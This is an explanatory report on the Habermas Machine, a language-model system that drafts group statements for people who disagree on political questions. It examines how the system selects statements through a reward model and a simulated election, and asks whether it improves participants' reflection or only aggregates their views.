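# The Habermas Machine: how it drafts, selects and revises group statements, and whether it improves reflection

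## What the system is for and how a session runs

The Habermas Machine is a computer system that writes short statements on political questions for small groups of people who disagree. Each member writes down an opinion, and the system returns a group statement, a text meant to express what all of them can endorse. Researchers at Google DeepMind, an artificial intelligence laboratory in London, built the system and, between January and August 2023, collected data from adults living in the UK. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) reported the results of their experiments, which involved 5,734 people, in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, published in *Science* that October. Much of the same team had already trained a forerunner to write what they then called consensus statements, which Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022) described in *Fine-tuning language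 models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*. The Habermas Machine is named after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who, as its designers read him, held that agreement will emerge when rational people deliberate under ideal conditions.

The designers had citizens' assemblies in mind, where a few dozen or a few hundred ordinary people, picked by lot to resemble the population, meet to discuss a contested issue. France, Canada and Iceland have all used large ones in making national policy. According to *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (2023), an assembly can take months to coordinate and cost a sum in the hundreds of thousands. Assemblies are also small, because only so many people can hold a discussion together. Tessler and colleagues point out that some participants get more of a hearing than others, that some exaggerate their views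 to sway the group, and that the wish to look good or to side with one's own camp can harden opinions.

In a follow-up paper, *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) describe a trilemma, a term they take from the political scientist James Fishkin. A procedure struggles to give everyone an equal voice, include very many people and have them think carefully about the issue, all at once. A national vote achieves equality and inclusion without much thought, while a well-run assembly achieves equality and thought but leaves out almost everybody. The designers mainly hope the machine can save time and include more people. It writes a statement in seconds, where a human mediator needs several minutes, and in principle it could take in hundreds of opinions, although groups in the 2023 experiments never had more than five discussants.

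### The parts of the system

The Habermas Machine contains two fine-tuned versions of Chinchilla, a large language model that DeepMind introduced in 2022 and is weak by current standards. A large language model is a program that learns patterns from a large body of text and uses them to produce new text. Fine-tuning adapts a model to a narrower job by training it further on a smaller set of examples from that job.

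The larger version, with 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), is the generative model, which drafts candidate statements from the group's opinions. The smaller one, with 1.4 billion, is a reward model, which outputs a score. Reward models usually estimate how much people in general would like a piece of writing. This one is personalized. It takes in the question, one participant's opinion and one candidate statement, and estimates how much that participant is likely to agree with the statement.

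The system combines individual rankings into a single result using the Schulze method, a voting rule for ranked ballots under which near-identical candidates do not split the vote. It uses this method both for a simulated election inside the machine, where the reward model's predictions serve as the ballots, and for a real election in which participants rank the statements themselves.

The Habermas Machine strictly follows a much older method called caucus mediation, in which a human mediator meets each party to a dispute in private and then proposes something that all of them might accept. The machine's participants never talk to one another.

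### One session, in order

A session takes about an hour and covers three questions, at roughly 15 minutes each. For each question, participants first read a position statement, which rewords the question as a claim, and rate their agreement on a seven-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". They also rate how important the question is. According to *Habermas Machine*, an explainer on the forum LessWrong that draws on the *Science* paper's supplementary materials, some participants rate a claim such as "Voting should be compulsory" while others rate its negation.

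Participants then get the first question, and each has five minutes to write an opinion of 10 to 200 words in private. The opinions averaged 65 words, and people typically gave a reason along with their position.

The system produces a set of initial group statements, normally four, from these opinions. Participants rate each statement for endorsement (how far they personally agree with it) and for the quality of its argument, whatever they think of its conclusion. They also rank the statements, and the system uses the Schulze method to pick a winner from the rankings.

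The winning statement goes back to the group for the critique round. Each participant writes a short paragraph, again in private, on what is wrong or right with it. The generative model uses the opinions, the first winner and the critiques to draft revised statements, which participants rate and rank as before. They then choose between the initial winner and the revised winner. The round ends with a brief survey on whether and how their views have changed, and the group goes on to the next question.

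Participants rate the position statements a second time only after discussing all three questions. The researchers use the two sets of ratings to calculate group agreement, the gap in percentage points between those who agree with the position statement and those who disagree. A group that splits four to one scores 60, and an even split scores zero. The delay makes the second rating less likely to merely reflect the last statement a participant read, since someone who discussed the voting age first spends about half an hour on other subjects before rating it again. But between the two ratings each participant writes an opinion, reads several statements, criticizes one, reads several more and votes twice, so an observer cannot tell from the change in rating alone which of these mattered.

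The LessWrong explainer reproduces a session on compulsory voting. The winning initial statement acknowledged that compulsion might have benefits but mostly opposed it, and suggested that the government invest in non-coercive ways of raising turnout, which no participant had proposed. The revision after the critiques changed only minor details. In the final survey, four of the five participants thought the government should not fine people who fail to vote, and the fifth, who had dropped out by the critique round, still disagreed.

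Participants write the opinions and critiques and cast the real votes, while the generative model writes the group statements in full. For each statement that participants see, it drafts 16 candidates, the reward model predicts how each participant would rank them, and the simulated election selects one. A set of four statements therefore takes 64 drafts, and participants never see the other 60. They know that an algorithm wrote the statements. No person or model checks facts or keeps the discussion on topic.

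In *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, a critical study of the design, Palomo Hernández (2025) counts only four occasions on which participants intervene, two to write and two to evaluate. The count is a little low because it omits the surveys and the choice between the two winners. The underlying complaint is harder to dismiss, because participants never answer one another and can learn each other's reasons only through the group statements.

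### Where the questions came from

The researchers wrote 175 seed questions and had Chinchilla generate 10,000 more like them. They then reviewed the results for safety, ethics, clarity and the potential to start a varied discussion, which left about 5,500 distinct questions. Typical questions include "Should we lower the voting age to 16?" and one on privatizing the National Health Service. Bakker and colleagues had used the same method on a smaller scale. They showed the model 10 of their 152 seed questions at a time and kept each new question if it was unique, which gave them 3,500. They then removed by hand those likely to draw out extremist views or discriminatory language, leaving 2,922.

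Palomo Hernández objects that this lets a language model and a few designers set the political agenda, without ever defining what they mean by "extremist" or "offensive". The wording of the questions matters too. One seed asks whether it would be good to "further" increase taxes on corporations, which can imply that these taxes have already gone up a lot. The objection seems right about the experiments, but it is weaker against the machine itself because, as Palomo Hernández grants, a group could run it on its own questions.

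The vetting limited the experiments to issues that the designers thought people could discuss without much risk of abuse, and more heated subjects might produce different results. Still, the group started out in disagreement in 803 of the 1,047 rounds of the main experiments.

### Combining judgments and improving them

One can make two different claims for a procedure like this. The aggregation claim is that it represents people's existing views better than rival procedures do. The reflection claim is that it leads people to better considered judgments by exposing them to reasons or information.

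Suppose three members of a group want to lower the voting age to 16 and two do not, but all five endorse a statement that proposes trying it in local elections first. The aggregation claim could be true of that session even if nobody learned anything, because the statement may reflect an overlap that was there from the start. For the reflection claim to be true, at least one of the five would have to end the session with a judgment that rests on better grounds than before.

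The philosophical term "considered judgment" comes from John Rawls. He wanted moral theory to start from judgments that people make in conditions least likely to distort their moral capacities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* breaks these conditions down into ability, opportunity and desire. The person should be reasonably well informed, should not be frightened or upset, and should have nothing to gain or lose by the answer. Rawls also discarded judgments that people make hesitantly.

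Philosophers dispute how strict the entry conditions should be. Some reply to Rawls that low confidence in a judgment is no reason to exclude it before examining it. Rechnitzer and Schmidt, in *Reflective Equilibrium is Enough*, would drop the conditions altogether. They think the method is stronger if it includes doubtful judgments and sorts them out during analysis and adjustment. The conditions also don't guarantee a sound result, since a calm, informed and disinterested person can still be confidently wrong.

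Whether a participant's view changes during a Habermas Machine session therefore doesn't prove whether they reflected. They may drift toward the majority without thinking about the issue, or give the same rating before and after but hold the view for much better reasons.

A session meets some of Rawls's conditions better than others. Participants write alone, with no one to impress or fear, which helps meet the condition of opportunity. Nothing they decide will take effect, so they have little to gain or lose, but also little reason to try hard. Sessions are weakest on information, because they include no briefing or experts. Even what the researchers called a virtual citizens' assembly, which brought together 200 people representative of the UK population for three weekly sessions, left out the fact-finding and expert testimony that are usual in assemblies.

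In *Nation in a Room*, Fishkin raises a similar worry about opinion polls. A poll can report opinion accurately and still miss the public's considered judgments, because people often talk mostly to those who agree with them, answer questions on which they have no real view, and have little incentive to study the issue. Better polling technique cannot fix this. By the same reasoning, a better method of combining unconsidered opinions represents them more faithfully but does not make them more considered.

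The Habermas Machine's designers, Tessler, Evans and colleagues, write that the original design "deliberately bracketed" the quality of deliberation and put the fair aggregation of opinions ahead of any evaluation of their substance. Palomo Hernández criticizes this approach because it treats preferences as formed outside the process and maximizes whatever preferences come in. Yet the *Science* paper reports that discussants often updated their views and converged, which is more than aggregation. Whether this updating amounted to reflection is a separate question, and the answer may differ between parts of the system.

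### Three tests for each component

Neither the philosophers nor the designers offer a way to check whether a single component supports the claim that the system improves reflection. The three tests below are this report's own, and other people might reasonably choose different ones.

Writing for five minutes affects participants directly, because they may start to give a reason and find that they don't have one. The simulated election acts only on the record of their views, using drafts and predicted ballots. It affects participants indirectly by determining which statements they read, and any reflection that follows happens while they are reading.

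To show that a component changes people's judgment, researchers need to compare groups that use it with groups that go through the same session without it. People who answer the same question twice within an hour can change their answers for many other reasons, including a guess at what the experimenters hope to see. Researchers also need to measure participants' judgment of the issue separately from their opinion of the statement, because participants may like a statement better when the component is present without changing their judgment of the issue.

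Agreement within a group is different from the quality of its members' reasons, which researchers can study separately. Tessler, Evans and colleagues mention existing work on how far participants give reasons for their views, and on how consistent the views within a group become. Language models can now do some of this measuring. Puschmann (2026), in *Can AI Gauge Deliberative Quality?*, used one to assess 64,223 German-language comments about climate change on X, on dimensions including rationality, civility, emotion and storytelling. Participants in the Habermas Machine sessions rated the quality of the argument in the group statement. Those ratings don't show whether the participants themselves reasoned better, because a model can write a well-argued statement for five people who have thought no harder about the question than they had before the session.

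## How candidate statements are drafted

The generative model drafts each candidate statement from a single text prompt that contains the question and every participant's opinion. In the critique round, the prompt also contains the first winning statement and the critiques. The system samples the model 16 times to get 16 drafts.

The drafts differ because a language model generates text partly by chance. At each step, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or piece of a word. In the 2022 forerunner, Bakker and colleagues had the model pick at random from the most likely tokens that together made up 80% of the probability. This excludes very unlikely tokens, but two drafts can still diverge after a few words. The researchers also shuffled the opinions before each draft, which added variety and made it matter less whose opinion came first.

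The forerunner's prompt opened by mentioning a citizens' jury, a small panel of members of the public that reports on an issue. The researchers thought these reports were a good template for a consensus statement. When they tried a simpler prompt without that opening, fine-tuning needed more data and was less reliable.

### Training on its own best drafts

One way to teach a model to write group statements would be to pay skilled people to write examples for it to imitate. Bakker and colleagues decided against this because earlier work on summarization had found that models trained this way learn to reproduce the examples, including the bad ones, at the expense of the real goal. Their model learned from its own best drafts instead, in a loop:

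1. The model drafts statements from a group's opinions. At the start there is nothing to fine-tune on, so the researchers only prompt it, first with instructions and later with three worked examples as well.
2. The group's members rate each statement for agreement and for quality, both on seven-point scales.
3. The researchers keep the statements with a high average quality rating.
4. They fine-tune the original Chinchilla on these statements and return to the first step with new participants.

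Participants in 2022 rated every statement twice, and the researchers discarded the ratings of those who were too inconsistent, about a third of participants in the training sessions. The first round produced 1,525 statements good enough to train on, and the second produced 2,355. The team stopped there because collecting data was expensive and the second round had improved the models only a little. A stricter quality cut-off gives better training examples but fewer of them. The paper's main text gives the cut-off as 6 out of 7, but according to the appendix, the researchers tried several and got the best results by training on all statements rated above 5.

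Tessler and colleagues used the same approach for the Habermas Machine, with more data. Their training set came from 2,473 participants, who discussed 1,630 questions in 578 groups. It included critiques as well as opinions, so one model could learn both to draft and to revise. They kept 12 topics out of the training data to test whether the model could handle unfamiliar subjects.

Bakker and colleagues explain that they trained the system on statements chosen for quality rather than agreement so that its drafts would keep taking different stances, giving the later selection step a range to choose from. If most people in the training sessions favored a tax on sugary drinks, for example, and the researchers kept only statements with high agreement, the model would have been trained on many statements in favor of the tax. It might then have learned to support the tax whatever the next group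 thought. Filtering for quality also keeps well-argued statements against the tax.

This only works if people rate statements highly for quality even when they disagree with them. The instructions encouraged this by defining a high-quality statement as one that is clear and coherent and justifies its position. But Bakker and colleagues concede that some participants may have used quality as a proxy for agreement.

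The generative model therefore learned mainly to write clearly and give reasons. Most of the push toward agreement comes later, and Tessler, Evans and colleagues attribute most of the statements' endorsement to the simulated election.

### Whether a statement fits its group

A model could get good ratings while making little use of the opinions in its prompt, simply by writing sensible, moderate statements that most British people could accept. Bakker and colleagues tested for this by silently leaving one or two of a group's five opinions out of the prompt. All five participants then rated the resulting statement without knowing whose opinion was missing.

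Participants whose opinions the researchers had left out of the prompt agreed with the statements less than the other participants did, by 0.47 points on the seven-point scale (95% confidence interval 0.21 to 0.73). Their quality ratings differed by only 0.10, which could be due to chance. The gap in agreement is good evidence that the statements depend on the particular opinions in the prompt. The results also suggest that participants can tell quality from agreement at least some of the time, which the training method relies on.

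Half a point is a small difference, since "somewhat agree" and "agree" are a full point apart. But the test probably understates how much the opinions matter as a whole, because someone whose opinion is left out will often share a view with someone whose opinion is included, and on about half of the questions the whole group was already on the same side. The test also covered the whole forerunner, including the step that picks the best of 16 drafts, so some of the gap may come from selection rather than drafting.

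The result gives basic support to the aggregation claim, because a statement can't represent a group unless it depends on what its members wrote. It has no bearing on the reflection claim, because participants rated the statement, and a person can agree with a statement more because it repeats their own opinion.

### A compromise that no participant proposed

In the compulsory-voting session, the drafts went beyond what the participants had written. The researchers used this session to compare one statement from each of four versions of the system: the full machine, one without fine-tuning, one without the simulated election, and one without either. The full machine's statement, which proposed investing in non-coercive ways of raising turnout, won the first vote.

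After the critiques, the group preferred a revision from the version that was fine-tuned but didn't use a simulated election. The choice made little difference because all four revisions closely resembled the first winning statement.

The forerunner did something similar with the question "Should we lower the speed limit on roads?" Bakker and colleagues picked this example at random from the divisive questions with three opinions. One participant wanted lower limits because fast driving pollutes, wastes fuel and kills people. Another thought the limits were mainly fine and liked the lower ones near schools. The third would leave the higher limits alone but reduce some of the lower ones in built-up areas and enforce them better. The model generated a statement that current limits were appropriate, that enforcement near schools should be stricter, and that people should be taught more about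 the harm speeding does, including wasted fuel and pollution.

No participant had asked for driver education. The first had offered pollution and fuel as reasons to lower the limits, and in the statement they became reasons to inform drivers. All three participants could accept that, but it gave the one who wanted lower limits no new reason to give them up. In both examples, the draft replaces part of a disputed question with a related proposal that few people oppose, encouraging voters in one and educating drivers in the other.

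Human mediators also suggest options that the parties haven't thought of, and this can be the most useful thing they do. Tessler, Evans and colleagues write that common ground often involves "novel syntheses and framings" that go beyond adding up the initial opinions. If a drafted statement offers a third option, a participant who had seen only a choice between fining non-voters and doing nothing can consider it and criticize it in the critique round. Blair and Larson (2025), in *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs*, also hope that such systems will find solutions no one had thought of. They recommend treating their own method's output as one more input for people to reflect on in a discussion until researchers understand these methods better.

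Finding a compromise is a large part of the thinking, but participants receive one ready-made in the statement. To arrive at non-coercive measures themselves, they would have to work out what supporters of compulsory voting want from it (presumably high turnout), what opponents dislike about it (presumably the coercion), and whether the first is possible without the second. Instead, they only have to find the statement agreeable. They also get no information about whether such measures work or what they cost.

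Participants also can't tell where the idea came from, because they never see each other's opinions. Someone who reads a call for non-coercive measures could reasonably assume that another member of the group suggested it, and take it more seriously for that reason.

*Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025), a study with Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders, proposes using language models to write new and more exploratory proposals, but considers it essential that people vote on them at the end. The Habermas Machine meets this condition. However, people can accept an option in a vote without having thought much about it. *Agora* (2026) describes a system that leaves more of the work to people. It uses AI personas to teach people how to find consensus, whereas the Habermas Machine uses AI to write the collective text.

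A new option gives participants a chance to reflect, but the design doesn't require them to take it. An experiment could measure how many do. Half of the groups would read a statement with the new option, half would read the same statement without it, and everyone would later explain the best case for and against their own position. None of the 2023 experiments made this comparison.

### How varied the drafts are

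The selection step can only choose from the drafts it has. According to Tessler, Evans and colleagues, the Habermas Machine had no special mechanism to make the candidates diverse or representative, beyond preventing exact duplicates. All sixteen drafts could therefore express the same position in different words. The researchers would like the whole set to reflect the balance of opinion in the group, with individual drafts that offer different compromises and favor different sides.

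Blair and Larson see a problem of power in how the options are written. Letting people write freely gives organizers less control over the agenda, because participants no longer have to choose from a fixed list. But if a language model then writes the options, it selects which parts of the opinions to emphasize and which trade-offs to make, in ways that nobody can inspect. Even if the later vote is fair, participants can't choose an option the model didn't write.

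Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, ask directly whether 16 drafts are enough. They use a standard from voting theory, the proportional veto core, which gives every part of a group the right to block some statements in proportion to its size. Roughly, 30% of a group can block a statement if they all prefer more than 70% of the possible drafts to it. With an infinite number of possible drafts the standard needs some slack, which they call ε. A coalition of |T| members in a group of n can then block a statement if they all prefer to it a set of drafts that the model would produce with a probability greater than

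1 − |T|/n + ε

A smaller ε gives better protection. Chooi and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, a set of ln(1/δ)/ε drafts will include at least one statement that no coalition can block.

For 16 drafts and a probability of 95%, ε is about 0.19. One member of a group of five is a fifth of the group, so a lone dissenter would have almost no protection, because they could block a statement only if they preferred about 99% of the model's possible statements to that one. With all 64 drafts that go into a set of four statements, ε falls to about 0.05 and the threshold to 85%. These are worst-case guarantees, and actual drafts may do much better. However, identifying an acceptable statement is harder than producing one. The number of drafts needed to identify one grows roughly with 1/ε², so halving ε takes about four times as many.

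The guarantee also depends on what the model tends to write. If it almost never drafts anything a minority would like, the minority gains little from its right to block. Chooi and colleagues acknowledge this, saying the source of the drafts has to be broadly acceptable to the voters. They tested several methods on preferences that ChatGPT had generated for imaginary people. Language models that wrote common-ground statements directly did well by this standard, but they did clearly worse when they were poorly matched to the population.

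Blair and Larson try to make the drafting itself fair. In their method, a language model prompted with one participant's opinion stands in for that participant. As the statement grows token by token, a search procedure scores each partial version by the lowest rating any stand-in gives it, and keeps the few with the highest scores. Always taking the safest next token may lead to noncommittal wording. Looking several tokens ahead helps to avoid this because the search can find a contentious opening that a later qualification makes acceptable.

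They tried this on three questions from the Habermas Machine's data, using Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024. They scored each statement by how surprising it was to the least satisfied stand-in, so lower scores are better. The average score was 2.87 for their best search, 6.35 for the best of four ordinary drafts, 9.67 for a prompted version of the Habermas Machine, and 15.69 for the original machine's statements.

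I wouldn't read too much into these numbers.

The search optimizes the same quantity that the score measures. Blair and Larson note that Llama both generated and scored the new statements, while Chinchilla had generated the original ones. No people rated the statements. In a separate check with 42 people's opinions on abortion, the stand-ins' scores had only a weak positive correlation with the people's own ratings.

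In *Habermolt* (2026), each participant has an AI agent that can write candidate statements. All the agents rank the resulting pool, and the Schulze method determines the winner. Users can edit or withdraw what their agent has submitted. Every participant can therefore add a statement to the pool, but because the agents also do the ranking, a user could take part with very little thought.

### From five people to a thousand

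The forerunner's prompt had room for only a handful of opinions, but that limit has mostly gone. Tessler and colleagues note that Gemini 1.5, a Google model from 2024, could take in a thousand opinions at once. It is less clear whether a statement for a thousand people would be worth reading.

Tessler, Evans and colleagues warn that optimizing for endorsement in large groups might lead to "short, bland statements that say little of substance". The reason, according to the study with Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders, is that people with different views agree more easily on abstract statements than on specific ones. A method that optimizes only for agreement will therefore tend to favor harmless statements, which are of little use as, for example, the basis for a peace agreement.

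One way around this is to produce a slate of statements for different subgroups instead of a single statement, as *Generative Social Choice* (2025) does. Its prompt instructs the model to write a strong opinion with one clear stance and to avoid listing several viewpoints. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) points out that the Habermas Machine could also be prompted to highlight where people disagree. Either kind of text might give readers more to think about than a consensus statement, because it would show them a position they don't hold.

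Large groups also make invented opinions hard to catch. A researcher can read five opinions and see that nobody mentioned non-coercive measures, but checking a statement against a thousand opinions takes much more work. Tessler, Evans and colleagues suggest having other models criticize the statements, and cite earlier work in which such criticism helped people find more flaws in summaries.

Drafts from newer models still need checking. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested 18 language models on 3,000 opinions about 10 public questions and found that their summaries tended to under-represent minority stances. Off-the-shelf models that judged the summaries had only limited agreement with human judges, so leaving the checking to them is risky. Summaries and group statements have different purposes, but a model that under-represents minority views in summaries may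 well do the same in group statements.

Tessler, Evans and colleagues' main proposal is to merge statements in stages. They imagine 1,000 residents at 100 virtual tables of 10. The machine would first produce a statement for each table. It would then treat each table as a participant and look for agreement within 10 clusters of 10 tables, and finally among the 10 clusters. This would take 111 small mediations instead of one huge one. Residents could read the statements at every level and see where a point was added or dropped, and each step would be small enough for a person to check.

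The proposal is untested, and even its tables are twice the size of the largest groups in the 2023 experiments. It could also lose minority views that a single large prompt might keep. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 residents share an objection and sit down at random. A typical table then has one of them, and if the table's statement omits the objection, the next stage never receives it. The objection of all 100 people could be lost this way, even if no table treated its one dissenter very unfairly. Organizers could seat the objectors together so that some tables' statements include their view, but then the result would depend on the seating plan.

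## How the system predicts what each participant will endorse

The personalized reward model predicts how each participant would rank the draft statements, and the system uses these rankings in a simulated election. This spares participants from reading all 64 drafts produced for a set of four statements. The drafts would total about 8,000 words, based on the machine's average of 126 words per statement in the experiment where Tessler and colleagues compared its statements with those of human mediators.

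### One model for everybody

The reward model is the 1.4-billion-parameter Chinchilla with a linear layer added at the end, so that it outputs a single score instead of next-token probabilities. The layer multiplies the model's internal values by learned weights and sums them. In the critique round, the prompt includes the participant's critique as well as the question, the opinion and the candidate statement.

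The system fills in each participant's ballot by running the model on each of the 16 drafts and sorting the drafts by score. A group of five therefore takes 80 runs for each statement that participants see.

All participants share one set of model weights, and the predictions are personalized only through the text in the prompt. The system can therefore make predictions for a newcomer immediately, with no record of past choices. But it has only a paragraph or so of text about each person, so two people who write the same opinion get the same predicted ballot, even if one would welcome a compromise and the other would hate it.

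### Learning from rankings

In the training sessions, participants ranked sets of four statements. A ranking of four contains six pairs (first over second, first over third, and so on), and the researchers trained the model on these pairs. They used the Bradley-Terry model, a standard formula for paired comparisons that dates from 1952. If draft A has the score s_A and draft B the score s_B, the probability that the participant prefers A is

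P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B))

Suppose the scores are 1.2 and 0.4. The difference is 0.8, and the formula gives a 69% chance that the participant prefers A.

Training then compares this prediction with the participant's actual choice. The penalty for each pair is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to that choice. If the participant preferred A, the penalty is about 0.37. If they preferred B, which the model gave only a 31% chance, the penalty is about 1.17, and training adjusts the two scores more. An auxiliary loss, or secondary training target, also uses the participants' quality ratings.

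The formula uses only the difference between scores, so scores of 5.2 and 4.4 would also give 69%. Each comparison comes from one person judging one question, so the comparisons don't put different people's scores on a common scale. If a draft scores 1.2 for one participant and 0.9 for another, that doesn't show that the first participant likes it more. This is a good reason to run the simulated election on rankings instead of raw scores.

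It also means the predicted ballot can't show whether a participant would accept any of the drafts. Someone who would reject all 16 still has a predicted favorite. That information comes only later, when participants rate the statements for endorsement.

Bakker and colleagues trained the forerunner's reward model on agreement ratings instead of rankings. They dropped every pair of statements that a participant had rated within one point of each other, which left 10,434 pairs. This improved the predictions even on test data that included one-point differences. The model also beat several simple rules, such as choosing the longest statement or the one that shared the most words with the participant's opinion, so it had learned to do more than match words.

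Here too, the researchers left out the roughly one third of participants whose ratings were too inconsistent. That makes sense for training, since a model learns very little from such ratings. But people like these would also take part in real sessions, and the model would probably predict their ballots less accurately, if only because their preferences aren't settled.

### A small trained model against a large prompted one

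Tessler and colleagues also tested whether they needed a specially trained reward model. They gave the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro the question and a participant's opinion, and used it to rank the candidate statements in two ways. In the first, they asked Gemini for a ranking. In the second, they ranked the statements by the probability Gemini assigned to each one's text, averaged over its tokens.

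Gemini did better than chance both ways, but always significantly worse than the small reward model. This was true for individual rankings and for the group result after a simulated election.

The second method is a strange test because the probability of a text after someone's opinion depends on how naturally the wording follows, and a person may dislike a statement that follows naturally. Asking for a ranking is fairer, and Gemini did worse there too. Tessler, Evans and colleagues think the small model did better mainly because it was fine-tuned on human preference data for exactly this task. That data included thousands of rankings by British participants, whose preferences Gemini had to predict without such training.

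Bakker and colleagues had already found something similar when they tested the earlier system as a whole. A fine-tuned version with 1.4 billion parameters, including its own reward model, beat a prompted version with 70 billion about three times out of four. But the small version had an advantage, because it learned from data that the researchers had collected with the large one.

### What newer models can predict

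Gemini 1.5 Pro is a weak model by the standards of late 2026, and tests of its successors point in different directions.

The results most like the original comparison come from *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues, 2025), which tested how well models predict which of two chatbot answers a user preferred. Guessing would be right half the time. On PRISM, one of the paper's datasets, which focuses on values and controversial subjects, Gemini 2.5 Pro was right 56.5% of the time, and 57.8% when given a description of the user inferred from earlier choices. A fine-tuned model with 8 billion parameters reached 64.3% without any information about the individual user.

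However, the researchers had kept only the pairs on which five AI judges strongly disagreed. When such judges disagree on a pair, several of them must be wrong, so this filter makes prompted models look worse than they would on ordinary pairs. On the other dataset, from the website Chatbot Arena, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the 8-billion-parameter model both scored about 68%. Ryan and colleagues suspect that Google may have trained Gemini on this public data.

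Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized RewardBench*, found the opposite order. Gemini 3 Flash, with no training for the task, scored highest, at 72 to 76% depending on the subject. The fine-tuned personalized models, all built on an 8-billion-parameter Llama, scored between 49 and 68%.

These numbers are also weak evidence about individual preferences. The users didn't choose between the answers. Gemini 3 Flash wrote both answers in each pair, one to satisfy a list of things the user cared about and one to avoid them. In the main test the models received no information about the user, so they could score well only where a user wanted what most people want. Human raters also found the answers written to avoid the user's wishes somewhat less helpful in general, which would have made the right choice easier to guess.

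*Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) compared predicted scores with human ratings of personalized answers. The correlation was only about 0.3, where 1 means both rank the answers in the same order and 0 means no relation. Small trained reward models did about as well as GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. But the human raters agreed only moderately with one another, and their pooled ratings may differ from those of the user each answer was personalized for.

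Methods for predicting individual preferences have improved gradually. *P-GenRM* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a reward model that infers what a user wants from past choices, writes a weighted list of criteria and scores each answer against it. It improved on earlier personalized models by 2.31% on average. Generating several lists and averaging in scores based on similar users' preferences added about 3% more. Using similar users' preferences may be fine for a chatbot, but it would be awkward in a vote, because the ballot of a participant who disagrees with people like them would partly reflect those people's views.

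None of these tests used group statements on political questions, so they can't show whether a current model would predict participants' endorsements better than the small Chinchilla does. The Habermas Machine experiment data are public, and rerunning the Gemini comparison with a 2026 model would be cheap.

Giving the model better information about each person may be a more promising way to improve the predictions. In *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (2025), Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues compared how much different kinds of information help. Examples of a person's past ratings helped most, followed by a value profile (a short description of the person's values that a language model writes from those ratings) and then demographic details such as age or religion. Demographics were very useful only for a survey of American political opinions, where they included party affiliation.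 The researchers also used about 3,100 ratings from the Habermas Machine experiments, but these were too few for a clear result.

The Habermas Machine collects examples of this kind in every session, when each participant ranks four statements on the same question before the system drafts any revisions. The reward model's prompt leaves these rankings out, and adding them would be an obvious thing to try.

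### Whose votes the model gets wrong

A reward model could be accurate on average and still predict some participants' preferences poorly. Tessler, Evans and colleagues compare its errors to a confusing ballot paper, which distorts an election if some voters find it harder to use than others. They argue that a fair system has to predict everyone's preferences equally well.

Suppose the model correctly predicts which of two statements a person prefers 75% of the time for four members of a group, but only 55% of the time for the fifth. The simulated election counts all five predicted ballots equally, but the fifth ballot is close to random. That member's actual preferences therefore have much less influence over which statements the group sees, and nobody in the session can tell that this is happening.

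The system may predict poorly for people who write very little. The minimum opinion is 10 words, so a participant could write "No, people should be free to stay at home if they want." From that, the model can easily predict a low rank for any draft in favor of fines, but it has almost no basis for predicting whether the participant would prefer a draft that proposes voting by phone or one that proposes more civics lessons. It presumably relies on the preferences of other people who wrote something similar. Slow writers may fare even worse. In the forerunner, the system drafted without the opinion of anyone who failed to finish within five minutes.

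Tessler, Evans and colleagues also worry about people who struggle to put their views into words, or who are most comfortable in another language or in non-standard English. Earlier research suggests that language models may predict these people's preferences less accurately. The training data came from UK residents on an online research platform and included too few people over 65, so predictions might be worse for a group of pensioners or a group in another country.

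The machine performed about as well with the representative UK sample as with the online volunteers, which is mildly reassuring so far. But this comparison can miss poor results for a small group, because most people in each sample may be easy to predict. The designers call for targeted tests. The most direct test would be to ask participants to rank all 16 drafts and compare the model's accuracy by age, first language and the length of their written opinion.

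The real vote limits the damage from prediction errors, because participants choose for themselves among the four statements they see. But they can't choose a draft that the simulated election has already eliminated.

### Letting people correct their predicted votes

Tessler, Evans and colleagues propose showing participants the predictions during the session so that they can correct mistakes. They also suggest that the system ask a participant a clarifying question when its prediction of their preferences is uncertain, and that it account for uncertainty instead of relying on a single best guess.

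Asking participants when the model is unsure only works if its confidence is realistic, meaning that when it gives a probability of 70%, it is right about 70% of the time. Sorensen and colleagues found that their trained models met this standard well. People can also read and correct the value profiles these models use. A participant could easily see that "strong belief in individual liberty" is wrong about them, whereas a list of 16 scores would mean little.

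Experience with *Habermolt*, where AI agents write opinions and rank statements for absent users, suggests that many people won't bother to make corrections. *Habermolt* reports that only 8 of the 91 users whose agents ran on the platform ever revised an opinion their agent had submitted, even though the platform sends weekly emails pointing out an action to review. Participants in a Habermas Machine session are present and paying attention, so more of them might make corrections. But few would check a ballot of 16 drafts, which means reading 2,000 words. The system could show them just the two or three pairs of drafts where its predictions are least certain.

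*Habermolt* reports that agents wrote opinions that differed more from one another when they first interviewed their users about the topic than when they worked from stored notes. In one discussion without such interviews, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same phrase. Longer notes didn't make the opinions more distinctive. The interviewed sample had only 33 opinions, but the result suggests that a couple of specific questions could make opinions more distinctive than a large file on each user would.

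Corrections could also encourage reflection. If the system predicts that a participant will rank a draft last but she likes it, she has a reason to ask what she actually thinks. Sorensen and colleagues loosely compare editing a value profile to Rawls's reflective equilibrium, in which people adjust their principles and their particular judgments until they fit together. The profile contains principles inferred from a person's judgments, which that person can accept or reject. Sorensen and colleagues didn't test whether editing a profile improves anyone's judgments, and a participant might accept the prediction just because it is on the screen.

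The platform behind *Habermolt* can't distinguish a user who corrects an agent's mistake from one who has changed their mind. Only a change of mind could be a sign of reflection, because a correction just improves the representation of an existing view. The designers suggest asking users which they mean, and a version of the Habermas Machine with editable ballots would need the same question.

### Present reactions and considered judgments

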